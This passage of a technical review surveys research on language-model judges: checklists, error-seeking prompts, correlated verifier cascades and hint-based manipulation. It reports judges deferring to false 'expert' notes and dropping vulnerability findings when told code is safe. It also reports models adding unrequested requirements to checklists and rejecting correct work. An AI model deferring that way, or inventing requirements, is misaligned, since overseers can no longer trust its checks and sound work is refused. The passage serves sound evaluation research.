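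Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains news summaries and answers based on retrieved passages. Here Opus wrote general checks for each dataset as a whole. The table includes J, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate.

| | SummEdits: passed / caught | J | RAGTruth: passed / caught | J |
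|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 91% / 76% | 67 | 81% / 88% | 69 |
| 3 checks | 86% / 77% | 64 | 78% / 93% | 70 |
| 6 checks | 80% / 81% | 60 | 56% / 96% | 52 |
| 10 checks | 77% / 84% | 60 | 41% / 95% | 36 |

The checklist did not clearly beat the single question on either dataset, and longer checklists did much worse on RAGTruth. One of the ten RAGTruth checks forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supported, and that check alone failed about half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Answering from several passages usually takes light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

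RAGTruth was also the only case in which the format of the checks mattered. The judge passed 41% of faithful responses when the ten checks were presented as a list, but 75% when the same checks were written as a paragraph. With the paragraph, the judge could still pass a sound answer that contained one borderline inference, whereas with the list any borderline No led to a rejection.

### Evidence for the yes/no form

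The evidence that yes/no questions are inherently better is weaker than it first appears. Sharma and colleagues compared judges' grades with those of nine human graders, using both a three-level scale (satisfied, partly satisfied and not satisfied) and a two-level one. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages a score for each level and reaches 1 when judge and human always match. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a difference of about 0.2.

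But they produced the two-level verdicts by counting "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". That removes every disagreement between those two levels, even if the judge is no better at reading the report. Fewer levels also make it easier to agree by luck. Someone guessing at random among equally common levels would score 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two, so guessing alone could produce a gap of about 17 points. Two levels are still practical because an acceptance decision needs a yes or no, but the checklist's author has to decide whether "partly satisfied" counts as a yes or a no.

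Jeong reports a larger effect. The rank correlation between judges' scores was 0.35 when they scored answers on general qualities and 0.82 when they used the frozen checklists. This is good evidence that a shared, specific standard makes judges more consistent. It doesn't isolate the effect of the yes/no form, because the checklists were also specific to each question and judges could still answer "partial". It also doesn't show that the judges were right, because Jeong compared language models only with each other and left validation by human experts for later work.

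Han and Kim came closer to testing the checklist format alone, because they split existing grading standards into lists of smaller criteria and changed nothing else. They measured agreement among five judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

| | Original standard | Same standard as a list |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.577 | 0.556 |
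| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.375 | 0.358 |
| USR (dialogue) | 0.659 | 0.663 |

The judges' agreement with people didn't improve on any of the three datasets either. This suggests that merely breaking a standard into parts adds little. It doesn't test giving a separate verdict on each item, because the judges still gave one overall score after reading the list.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) likewise reports that checklists don't always improve evaluation. Even the unhelpful items often overlapped with items people had written, so a check isn't necessarily useful because a person wrote it. The experiments used one English dataset for comparing pairs of responses and one for scoring single responses, too few to show which tasks benefit.

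### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Because a shared checklist makes judges more consistent, rewriting the checks on which judges disagree might improve the checklist. This method needs no human labels, and Han and Kim tested whether it works. For each dataset, they had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the most disputed checks and, as a control, the same number of other checks.

On SummEval, clarifying the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control left it at 0.572. But the correlation between the judges' scores and the experts' did not improve, going from 0.501 to 0.494. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three, agreement with people was slightly lower after clarifying the disputed criteria than after clarifying the others, though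 this could be due to chance.

Suppose a check asks whether a summary covers "the important points", and judges disagree about whether dates count. If an editor adds that they do, all the judges will agree, but the experts may have thought that dates were unimportant. Disagreement shows where a check is ambiguous, but resolving it takes someone who knows the intended standard.

Judges that apply identical criteria can also share errors, even when they are different kinds of model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On all seven datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

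Rao and Callison-Burch then looked at the 84 errors Jev had been most confident about. Three other judges gave 252 verdicts on those items, and 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. The human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the judges also repeated Jev's answer on items where the raters were unanimous. These conclusions held whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or the whole list at once.

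The shared error is often excessive strictness. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans and had experts grade 100 pairs of plans against ten-item checklists. Taking the experts' grades as correct, three leading judges each falsely accepted 2% to 11% of the items that plans failed and falsely rejected 51% to 78% of the items that plans satisfied.

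The gap is partly due to the experts and the automated grader applying different standards. The experts tended to mark an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The automated grader failed an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. Each yes/no item was therefore itself a list of checks that all had to pass, so false rejections compounded in the same way as before.

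Some of the items may also have been unnecessary. A model had extracted them from published papers, and experts rated 84% of them as at least necessary for a good plan. That's a high share, but it leaves an average of 1.6 items per ten-item checklist that a good plan might not need. Goel and colleagues score a plan by the fraction of items it satisfies, so failing one unnecessary item lowers the score by a tenth of the maximum. If a plan had to pass every item, failing that one could be enough to reject it.

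### A separate checker for each aspect

A system can give each question to a separate judge instead of giving one judge the whole list. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) did this in *Multi-Agent Verification* to choose among answers. A model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each judge approved or rejected every answer on one aspect, such as mathematical correctness or logical soundness, and the answer with the most approvals won.

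In one example from Lifshitz and colleagues, five checkers examined a wrong solution to a maths problem. Three found the mistake. A fourth, which gave its verdict without reasoning step by step, missed it. The fifth had to check unit conversions and approved the solution because the problem contained no units. The majority still rejected the solution, but two more checkers with irrelevant questions would have made the vote four to three in favour. A checker whose question doesn't apply should therefore abstain, and the voting rule shouldn't count abstentions as approval. Lifshitz and colleagues reduced the problem by using a validation set to pick the checkers that worked best on each type of task.

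They tested eight models on four benchmarks and compared the method with choosing the most common of the 16 answers. The checkers did better in 25 of the 32 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in six. Weak models often gained a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 62% to 75% on programming problems. Five of the six losses were for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the strongest solvers on most of the benchmarks. With 100 to 300 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

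These gains may not come from checking aspects separately. The checkers also used two different models and several strategies, such as going through a solution step by step or rephrasing it, and a vote among answers involves no checking at all. The method of Kwok and colleagues leaves the same uncertainty because it combined separate scoring criteria with repeated runs and finer scores.

### Revising a checklist without spoiling it

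Asgari and colleagues found that asking a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguity, as many developers do, can make the checklist reject correct reports. They had Claude models revise the handwritten security checks over four rounds. In two runs with Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% and 11%. It fell to 6% with Haiku and 64% with Sonnet. The models had mostly added requirements that weren't in the task, above all that the report should recommend fixes.

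Having the model test its own checklist didn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Opus wrote sample reports along with the verdict each should get, and a judge graded them. The judge's verdicts matched Opus's on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, while the checklist kept failing 94% of the real correct reports. Opus had written its "correct" samples to the same mistaken standard.

Labelled examples worked much better. After Opus saw 36 reports marked "pass" or "fail", its revised checklist passed 81% to 83% of correct reports, up from 6%, and still caught every flaw the earlier version had caught. The new checklist treated recommendations as optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That question caught all 12 of the omissions that the handwritten checks had missed. When Opus then reviewed this checklist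 without labels, it deleted the open question as "vague", and the checklist caught just 25% of those omissions in one run and 8% in another.

To see which checks are useful, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejection equally among the *m* checks that answered No, so each gets a share of 1/*m*. This share is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. If someone adds the checks one by one in random order, the verdict changes when the first of those *m* checks is added, and each is equally likely to be first.

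A check's credit for catches is the sum of its shares over flawed outputs, and its blame for false rejections is the sum over correct outputs. In the storage case, two flawed reports failed only the check for invented exposures, and a third failed that check and three others, so the check's credit is 1 + 1 + ¼ = 2.25. Its blame is zero, and deleting it would let two bad reports through. The check that the payroll folder was in the right account has a credit of ¼, and deleting it alone would change none of the nine verdicts.

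By this measure, the models deleted the wrong checks. Of 186 checks they removed across the security experiments, 78 had been the only check to catch a particular flawed report, and just 2 had ever failed a correct report.

Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend treating each proposed edit like a change to code. Their rules block deleting the only check that catches a flaw, block adding a check that fails a correct output, and protect checks that came from people or labelled examples. On the security reports, these rules kept nine of ten revised checklists within five points of their original quality. On RAGTruth they kept the checklist at its starting level, but on SummEdits they recovered only part of the loss, because much of what the checklist had gained from the labels was in clauses within longer checks.

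Limiting a model to deleting or merging checks was also safe on the security reports and nearly safe on RAGTruth. On SummEdits, the share of correct summaries that passed fell by 8 points because merging had produced longer, stricter checks.

A check's credit depends on the labelled examples available, so a check for a rare fault gets no credit if no example contains that fault, however important the check may be. Asgari and colleagues advise keeping at least two labelled examples of every rare fault. They also advise recalculating the credits after each accepted change, because two checks may each be safe to delete only while the other remains.

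## Telling the judge to look for errors

Unlike a checklist, which lists the faults that matter in a particular task, an error-seeking prompt leaves the judge to find them, so the prompt can be a single sentence that fits almost any task.

The reason for using one is that judges tend to answer yes when a prompt asks whether an answer is correct. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated this tendency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise accepts the answer with probability $P_+$. The two error rates are then

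$$a = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad r = (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

For Llama 2 70B, $P_c$ was 0.66 and $P_+$ was 0.99, so it accepted about 34% of wrong answers and rejected almost no correct ones. GPT-4 was more accurate, but it also accepted wrong answers (about 9%) more often than it rejected correct ones (about 4%). The 14 judges of feedback on student programs also accepted too readily. Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the largest share of valid feedback (16.2%).

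An error-seeking prompt might have the same two effects. It is important to distinguish whether it improves discrimination, which would raise *d′*, or only makes the judge stricter, which would lower the criterion.

### When more rejections help

A stricter threshold can be useful even if discrimination stays the same. The typical judge in the feedback study caught roughly 25% of invalid feedback and rejected about 4% of valid feedback, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a criterion of +1.2. If a prompt moved the criterion to zero and changed nothing else, the judge would catch about 70% and wrongly reject about 30%. J would rise from 21 to 41 points. But only 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so about five in six rejections would be mistaken.

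Other judges are already too strict. In Chang (2026), *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims that two things were associated. Telling that judge to be sceptical would probably make the problem worse, and Chang warns that too sceptical a tone can itself cause excessive rejection. So it's worth measuring whether a judge accepts too much or rejects too much before changing its prompt.

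Researchers can also change a judge's strictness without changing its prompt. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, recorded internal activity just before the judges assessed a step of a maths solution. They subtracted the average activity before false acceptances from the average before correct rejections. Adding this difference to a judge's activity during a new check made the judge stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient.

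In one case, a solution had simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. The ordinary judge repeated the mistake and approved the solution, while the stricter one recalculated and got *x* + 59. Across many solutions, the adjustment that made the judge stricter helped it catch more errors but also led it to certify fewer correct solutions. The researchers improved overall results only after adding a small classifier that estimated whether each solution was correct and set the direction of the adjustment accordingly.

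### Three prompts for the same code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested prompts on over 700 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (a collection of short Python problems) and QuixBugs (a small set of algorithms with known bugs). Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Without running any code, five models read a task's requirement and one of its programs, and decided whether the program met the requirement.

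The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the MBPP results, with the false acceptance rate before the false rejection rate.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% / 35.9% | 0% / 74.1% | near 0% / 87.9% |
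| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% / 34.7% | 11.1% / 35.1% | 7.7% / 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% / 58.5% | 6.9% / 55.7% | 5.4% / 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% / 74.7% | 0.4% / 91.9% | 1.9% / 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% / 60.9% | 7.1% / 47.8% | 4.3% / 74.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the shortest prompt, it accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones. With the longest, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones. The longest prompt therefore added about 14 false rejections for each extra bug caught. GPT-4o's J fell from 60 points to 26 with the explanation and to about 12 with the fix.

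A stricter threshold is enough to explain these results. GPT-4o's *d′* was about 2.15 with the shortest prompt. If the request for an explanation left that unchanged and only moved the threshold until GPT-4o rejected 74.1% of correct programs, it should have missed about 0.3% of the buggy ones, or one or two programs. It missed none, which is close enough that we don't need to assume it got better at recognising bugs.

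The effect was weaker and less regular in the other models. Asking for an explanation made Mistral more lenient on MBPP and raised its J from 34 to 45 points. But for all five models, J was lower with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

These prompts asked for explanation and repair rather than refutation, so they are only indirect evidence about error-seeking prompts. They also asked for the verdict first, so a model couldn't use its written explanation to reach it, and the harm doesn't show that reasoning before a verdict is bad. One possible cause of the harm is that asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing.

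The explanations suggest that most of the false rejections were unreasonable. Some may be reasonable, because short task descriptions can have more than one valid reading and the benchmark measures correctness only against its own solution. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections and found that 48% were claims of an error in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% were claims of a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

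Even correct rejections often came with a wrong diagnosis. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation described the symptom in at least 95% of cases but the type of bug in only 58% to 71%, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also labeled the explanations. A programmer who follows a wrong diagnosis may fix the wrong thing.

In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tried two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One had the model list the program's obligations and then check each. The other had it describe what the requirement called for and what the program did, then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52% of correct programs with the simple prompt, 72% with the list of obligations and 85% with the comparison. On MBPP, however,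 the list of obligations lowered its acceptance rate from 64% to 48%.

That experiment included only correct programs, so it can't show whether the better-scoring prompts helped the judges tell correct programs from buggy ones or just made them more lenient. The comparison prompt is worth trying, but it still needs to be tested on buggy programs.

### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix is more useful than an explanation in one respect, which is that a computer can run it. Jin and Chen (2026) used this to filter the false rejections that their longest prompt had caused. Whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, their system ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description. It then followed these rules:

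| Original program | Proposed fix | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests, asks the model to judge again up to twice, and otherwise keeps its verdict |

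The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases, typically by 2.5 points on QuixBugs, where the tests were weaker.

For GPT-4o on MBPP, the filter roughly undid the damage from the long prompt. The filtered verdicts had 0.4% false acceptances and 40% false rejections, for a J of about 60 points, the same as with the shortest prompt and no filter. For the other four models, the filtered verdicts had a J 18 to 53 points higher than the shortest prompt's.

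Much of this effect came from the tests, though. Anyone who has good tests should run them on the original program first, and may not need the judge's verdict. The fix is most useful when the tests are incomplete, because it turns a vague complaint into a claim about behaviour. If the original and the fix return different outputs for some input, a person or another check can work out which output meets the requirement. If no such input is found, there is little reason to act on the complaint.

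### Twelve ways to look for a flawed proof

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing error-seeking prompts. Its first finding was much like Jin and Chen's. A strict step-by-step grading prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made the models reject many correct proofs. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points at high reasoning effort, so strong reasoning models can be just as vulnerable to an overly strict prompt as older ones.

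Naik and colleagues asked whether a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, missed errors because it couldn't recognise them or because it didn't look for them properly. When it wrongly accepted a proof, it had either repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or noticed a gap, supplied the missing argument itself and given the proof credit for it.

They had the coding agent Claude Code write and refine prompts aimed at these habits, using 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones. Of the 12 resulting prompts, one told the judge to try to disprove every lemma with a small counterexample. Another checked whether each "therefore" really followed. A third used the judge's habit of filling gaps to find them, by telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed a specific change. The strictest told the judge to assume the proof was wrong and to reject it if there was any doubt.

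At least one prompt led the judge to the actual error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs. The most severe prompt did so in only 108, so telling the judge to doubt everything worked less well than giving it several specific things to look for. The 137 is inflated because Claude Code kept refining the prompts until they caught nearly all the errors in those same proofs. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B also flagged 137, but Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90.

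The individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and letting any one of them veto a proof would have rejected at least as many. Naik and colleagues therefore searched again, this time for a combination that maximised balanced accuracy. The resulting system uses 12 readings, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with different specialised ones. It accepts a proof that passes at least 8 of the 12.

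This combination lowered both error rates. On ProofBench, one of the three sets of human-graded proofs, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, equivalent to a rise in J from 51 to 70 points. Error-seeking doesn't account for all of this gain, because the comparison was between 12 readings and one, and repeated readings alone can remove chance errors. But the result suggests that specific instructions can make a judge do useful checking that it would otherwise skip.

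### Asserting a fault and asking for a check

An error-seeking prompt can be worded as a question about whether there is a fault or as a statement that there is one. Experiments on false hints suggest that this small difference in wording has a large effect.

In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave four models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired versions, all from real software projects. The prompts differed only in a hint, which ranged from stating that the file had a particular kind of vulnerability to stating that it had none.

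| Model | Repaired files flagged, no hint | Vulnerable files flagged, no hint | Vulnerable files flagged, told "none" | Actual vulnerability found, no hint | Actual vulnerability found, told "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 97% | 4% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 68% | 9% | 20% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 96% | 79% | 41% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 97% | 54% | 33% | 29% |

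Telling the models that the code was free of vulnerabilities lowered the share of vulnerable files they flagged by 16 to 93 percentage points. Without a hint, they had flagged repaired files almost as often as vulnerable ones (J under 3 points), so the hint could not have reduced their ability to tell the two apart by much. For Gemini and DeepSeek, most of the flags that disappeared had pointed to something other than the actual vulnerability, but GPT-4o mini lost nearly all its correct findings.

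Telling the models that a vulnerability was present raised false rejections by only 1 to 14 points. Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that false reassurance is much more powerful than false suspicion. That may be true of these models, but a judge that already flags 97% of repaired files can hardly flag more, so the comparison is uneven. In ordinary code review, the reassurance can come from the author's description of the change, so it's safer for the judge to assess the code before seeing that description.

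Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a false hint sways judges that can check the facts by querying databases, inspecting files and running code. Each judge assessed an AI agent's work three times without a hint, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the same work three more times with one added sentence, in which an expert confidently contradicted that verdict.

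The false note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. The rate varied a lot between datasets, and in the worst case Qwen3-235B reversed 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76%. When the note accompanied every item it had judged correctly, its accuracy fell to 47%, the lowest of the four.

The judges often had the evidence they needed. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 in the database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then failed the agent because the expert had failed it. About 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed this pattern. In other reversals, the judge invented a requirement or stopped looking as soon as something seemed to support the note.

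Brown and colleagues also varied the wording. They gave Sonnet the records of failed runs with a list of possible faults. Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the faults it had previously left unmarked when a note stated that they were present, but only 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them. The word "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". There was no answer key for the individual faults, so some of the newly marked ones may have been real, and the results show how much each wording changed Sonnet's judgments but not how much it misled Sonnet.

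Claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did on four of the five datasets, the opposite of the pattern in the security study. The two results are compatible if a hint has the most effect when it goes against the verdict the judge usually gives. In the security study, the judges were already flagging nearly everything, so only reassurance could change many of their verdicts.

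Telling Sonnet in the prompt that earlier reviews might be unreliable, and that it should decide from the evidence, cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for each criterion cut harmful reversals only to 16%, probably because it could cite real evidence and still defer to the expert. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is simpler.

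### What the judge did before

A judge's strictness can also depend on work it has already done in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models check maths solutions under five wordings of the request. In some runs, the conversation already contained the model's check and repair of a different problem. In others, it contained an unrelated exchange of about the same length.

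The earlier check and repair lowered false rejections in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange. Results on wrong solutions with the same context showed that this drop came from a shift in the criterion towards acceptance, which occurred in all 15 combinations. There was no detectable gain in *d′*, but the test for *d′* was only half as sensitive, so a small gain is possible.

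The extra leniency helped here. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of one model's false rejections and judged 41 of them to be plainly wrong. In one, the model agreed that 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years made 300 and still marked the step as faulty. The catch rate fell by less than 2 points, so balanced accuracy improved slightly. The same change would harm a judge that accepts too much. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, became slightly stricter instead.

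This is almost the reverse of Jin and Chen's result, in which asking for a repair made judges stricter. The results probably differ because Jin and Chen asked for a fix to the program under review, while here the repair was finished and concerned another problem. Either way, developers can unintentionally move the threshold by rearranging a pipeline. Starting every check in a new conversation avoids this.

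The study also shows that other settings can matter much more. Letting the two Qwen models reason before answering cut their false rejection rates from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%, though they produced about 18 times as much output. Telling the second model to be strict raised its false rejection rate by 12.3 points. If a judge often accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, it is therefore better to try more reasoning before stricter instructions.

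### Wording the prompt

Suppose a judge has to review a function that should return the largest number in a list. A poor prompt might be:

> You are an extremely sceptical expert. A previous reviewer has found a bug in this function. Identify the bug, explain it and rewrite the function. If you have any doubt, answer FAIL.

A better one would be:

> Below are a requirement and a function. Is there any permitted input for which the function breaks the requirement? Work through the code before you decide. The function may be correct. To report a fault, quote the part of the requirement that the function breaks, then give one input, the output the requirement calls for, and the output you expect from the function. Do not report style, speed, or cases the requirement does not cover. If you cannot give such an input, answer "no fault found".

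The poor prompt asserts that there is a bug and attributes the claim to a reviewer, the kind of wording that influenced Brown and colleagues' judges most. The better prompt asks whether there is a bug and has the judge reason before giving a verdict. It doesn't request a rewrite, because doing so could lead the judge to assume that something needs changing.

Requiring a specific input addresses the most common false rejection in the code study, a claimed logic error with no example to support it. The judge has to state, for instance, that the function should return −3 for the list −3, −7 but returns 0, rather than that it "may fail in some cases". For a summary, the judge would have to give a sentence from the source that contradicts it, and for a proof, a case in which a lemma is false.

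A judge needs the "no fault found" option because a prompt that asks only for faults leaves it with no correct response to a correct output. Choosing that option should be as easy as rejecting the output. Examples can reinforce this. In the test on replaced documents, the fix for the over-strict Qwen judge included an example of a correct answer passing.

In the final step, which takes place outside the prompt, a program runs the function on −3, −7. If it returns −3, the complaint was wrong, and if it returns 0, the fault is real. The expected output still has to come from the requirement, not from the judge's own calculation. When nothing can be run, a separate judge in a new conversation can check whether the quoted evidence supports the complaint, without seeing the first judge's verdict. Some bug-finding systems also try to refute each reported fault in several stages.

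This step can improve discrimination even if the prompt only moves the threshold. Suppose the judge reports faults in a share *H* of wrong outputs and a share *F* of correct ones. If testing confirms a share *q* of the reports on wrong outputs and a share *e* of those on correct outputs, then

$$\text{catch rate} = Hq, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = Fe.$$

A strict prompt does much less harm when a reported error counts only if a test confirms it. The strictest version of the judge in the running example had a catch rate of 97% and a false rejection rate of 54%. If testing confirms 90% of its error reports on wrong outputs and 10% of those on correct outputs, the catch rate falls to 87% and the false rejection rate to 5%, which raises J from 43 points to 82.

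The value of *q* may be much lower than 90%, because judges often reject a wrong output for the wrong reason. When judges in the security study had no hint, only 29% to 42% of their flags on vulnerable files identified the actual vulnerability. With a *q* of 40%, the catch rate in the example would be 39%. The judge itself would be no worse, but the original 97% would have included many faults that it never identified.

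Nobody has tested the better prompt above as a whole, and each part of it could affect another judge differently. The prompt therefore needs its own run on the labelled test set, with both error rates recorded before and after testing the faults the judge claims to have found.

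## Putting the methods in order and combining them

One way to combine two methods is to have a judge report faults and then have a program test each report. Any combination needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one. When checks run in series, an output passes only if every check accepts it, whereas an any-pass rule requires only one acceptance.

Requiring an output to pass every check in a series reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. An any-pass rule, which accepts an output that passes at least one check, has the opposite effects. It suits checks that each recognise only some correct outputs, such as an exact match with a reference answer followed by a judge that looks for the same answer in other words.

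### What a second judge adds

The effect of either rule depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose that two judges each accept a share $p$ of wrong outputs, and that their verdicts on those outputs have a correlation of $\rho$. The share that both accept is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the share that two independent judges would both accept, and the second is what shared errors add. If $\rho$ is 1, the total is $p$ and the second judge changes nothing. The formula also works for correct outputs, with $p$ as the share of correct outputs that each judge accepts. An any-pass rule, which accepts an output if either judge does, accepts $2p$ minus the formula's total.

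The table adds a second, equally good judge to the running example, where 70% of outputs are correct.

| Rule | Correlation | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both must accept | 0 | 9% | 19% | 4.5% |
| Both must accept | 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Both must accept | 1 | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |
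| Either may accept | 0 | 51% | 1% | 18.1% |
| Either may accept | 0.5 | 40.5% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

When both must accept, a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain in J, from 12 points to 6. Requiring both to accept can still be the right choice when false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. *Bounded Loops* (2026), on software that decides when an AI agent has finished a task, treats a check that accepts everything as worse than one that rejects everything, because it certifies broken work.

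False rejections also matter less if the system can try again. *Odds Law* implies that, with unlimited attempts, the average number needed is one divided by the share of outputs that pass, or about 1.4 with one judge and 1.7 with two independent judges.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that two verdicts on each labelled wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation. If each judge accepts 60 of 200 wrong outputs and both accept the same 39, the shares are 0.30 and 0.195, and $\rho$ is (0.195 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.5. As in any test of a judge, the wrong outputs have to come from the system it will check.

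### Why later checks catch less

The first judge has already removed the wrong outputs it detects most easily, so those that reach the second judge are not a random sample. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors, the second judge accepts 65% of the wrong outputs that reach it, although it accepts only 30% of wrong outputs in general.

The effect grows with each added check. In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are correct, each check accepts 30% of wrong outputs, the correlation is 0.3, and no check rejects a correct output. The second check then accepts 51% of the wrong outputs it receives, and the fifth accepts 74%. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent.

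Adding checks can even make the accepted outputs worse. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct outputs on average, but a fair number of wrong outputs are almost certain to pass and few correct ones are. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then the checks have rejected nearly all the correct outputs, so errors the judge can't detect make up more of what is left.

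Han's model treats the checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one judge better than a mixture of methods. Han has tested it only on simulated data, so the exact numbers matter less than the resulting advice to add a different kind of check instead of more of the same kind.

A long series of tests can also reject most of the good work. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates this for a developer deciding which versions of a model to release. In this example, there are 100 unsuitable versions for every suitable one. Each test passes 30% of unsuitable versions and fails 5% of suitable ones, and the developer wants 99% of released versions to be suitable.

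| Correlation of underlying scores | Tests needed if all must pass | Suitable versions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These correlations are between the scores behind the verdicts, so they aren't comparable with $\rho$ above. For example, when half of the candidates pass, a score correlation of 0.5 gives a verdict correlation of only 1/3.

If the tests were independent, the developer could require only 15 passes out of 20 and keep almost every suitable version. But if the test scores had a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes would miss the target.

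Misjudging the correlation can do more damage than choosing a slightly worse rule. In Pollanen's example with 12 tests and 500 versions, a developer who assumes a correlation of 0.2 expects 94% of the released versions to be suitable, but if the correlation is really 0.4, only 62% are.

### Refute-or-Promote

Refute-or-Promote, Agarwal's method for finding software flaws, combines error-seeking prompts, execution and a judge from another model family. Agarwal developed it over 31 days, on targets that included security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. It checks claims that a flaw exists, so a false acceptance is a report of a flaw that isn't real.

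Several AI agents first look for possible flaws, each in a different part of the code and with different background material. Each has to explain why its own finding might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. |
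| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it, with differing amounts of background. One of the refuters is a stronger model. |
| C | An agent runs a test of the flaw, and others challenge its severity rating. |
| D | A model from another family reviews a short summary and the relevant parts of the code. |

A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can provisionally move on to stage D. A person reviews the candidates that remain and can overrule the agents.

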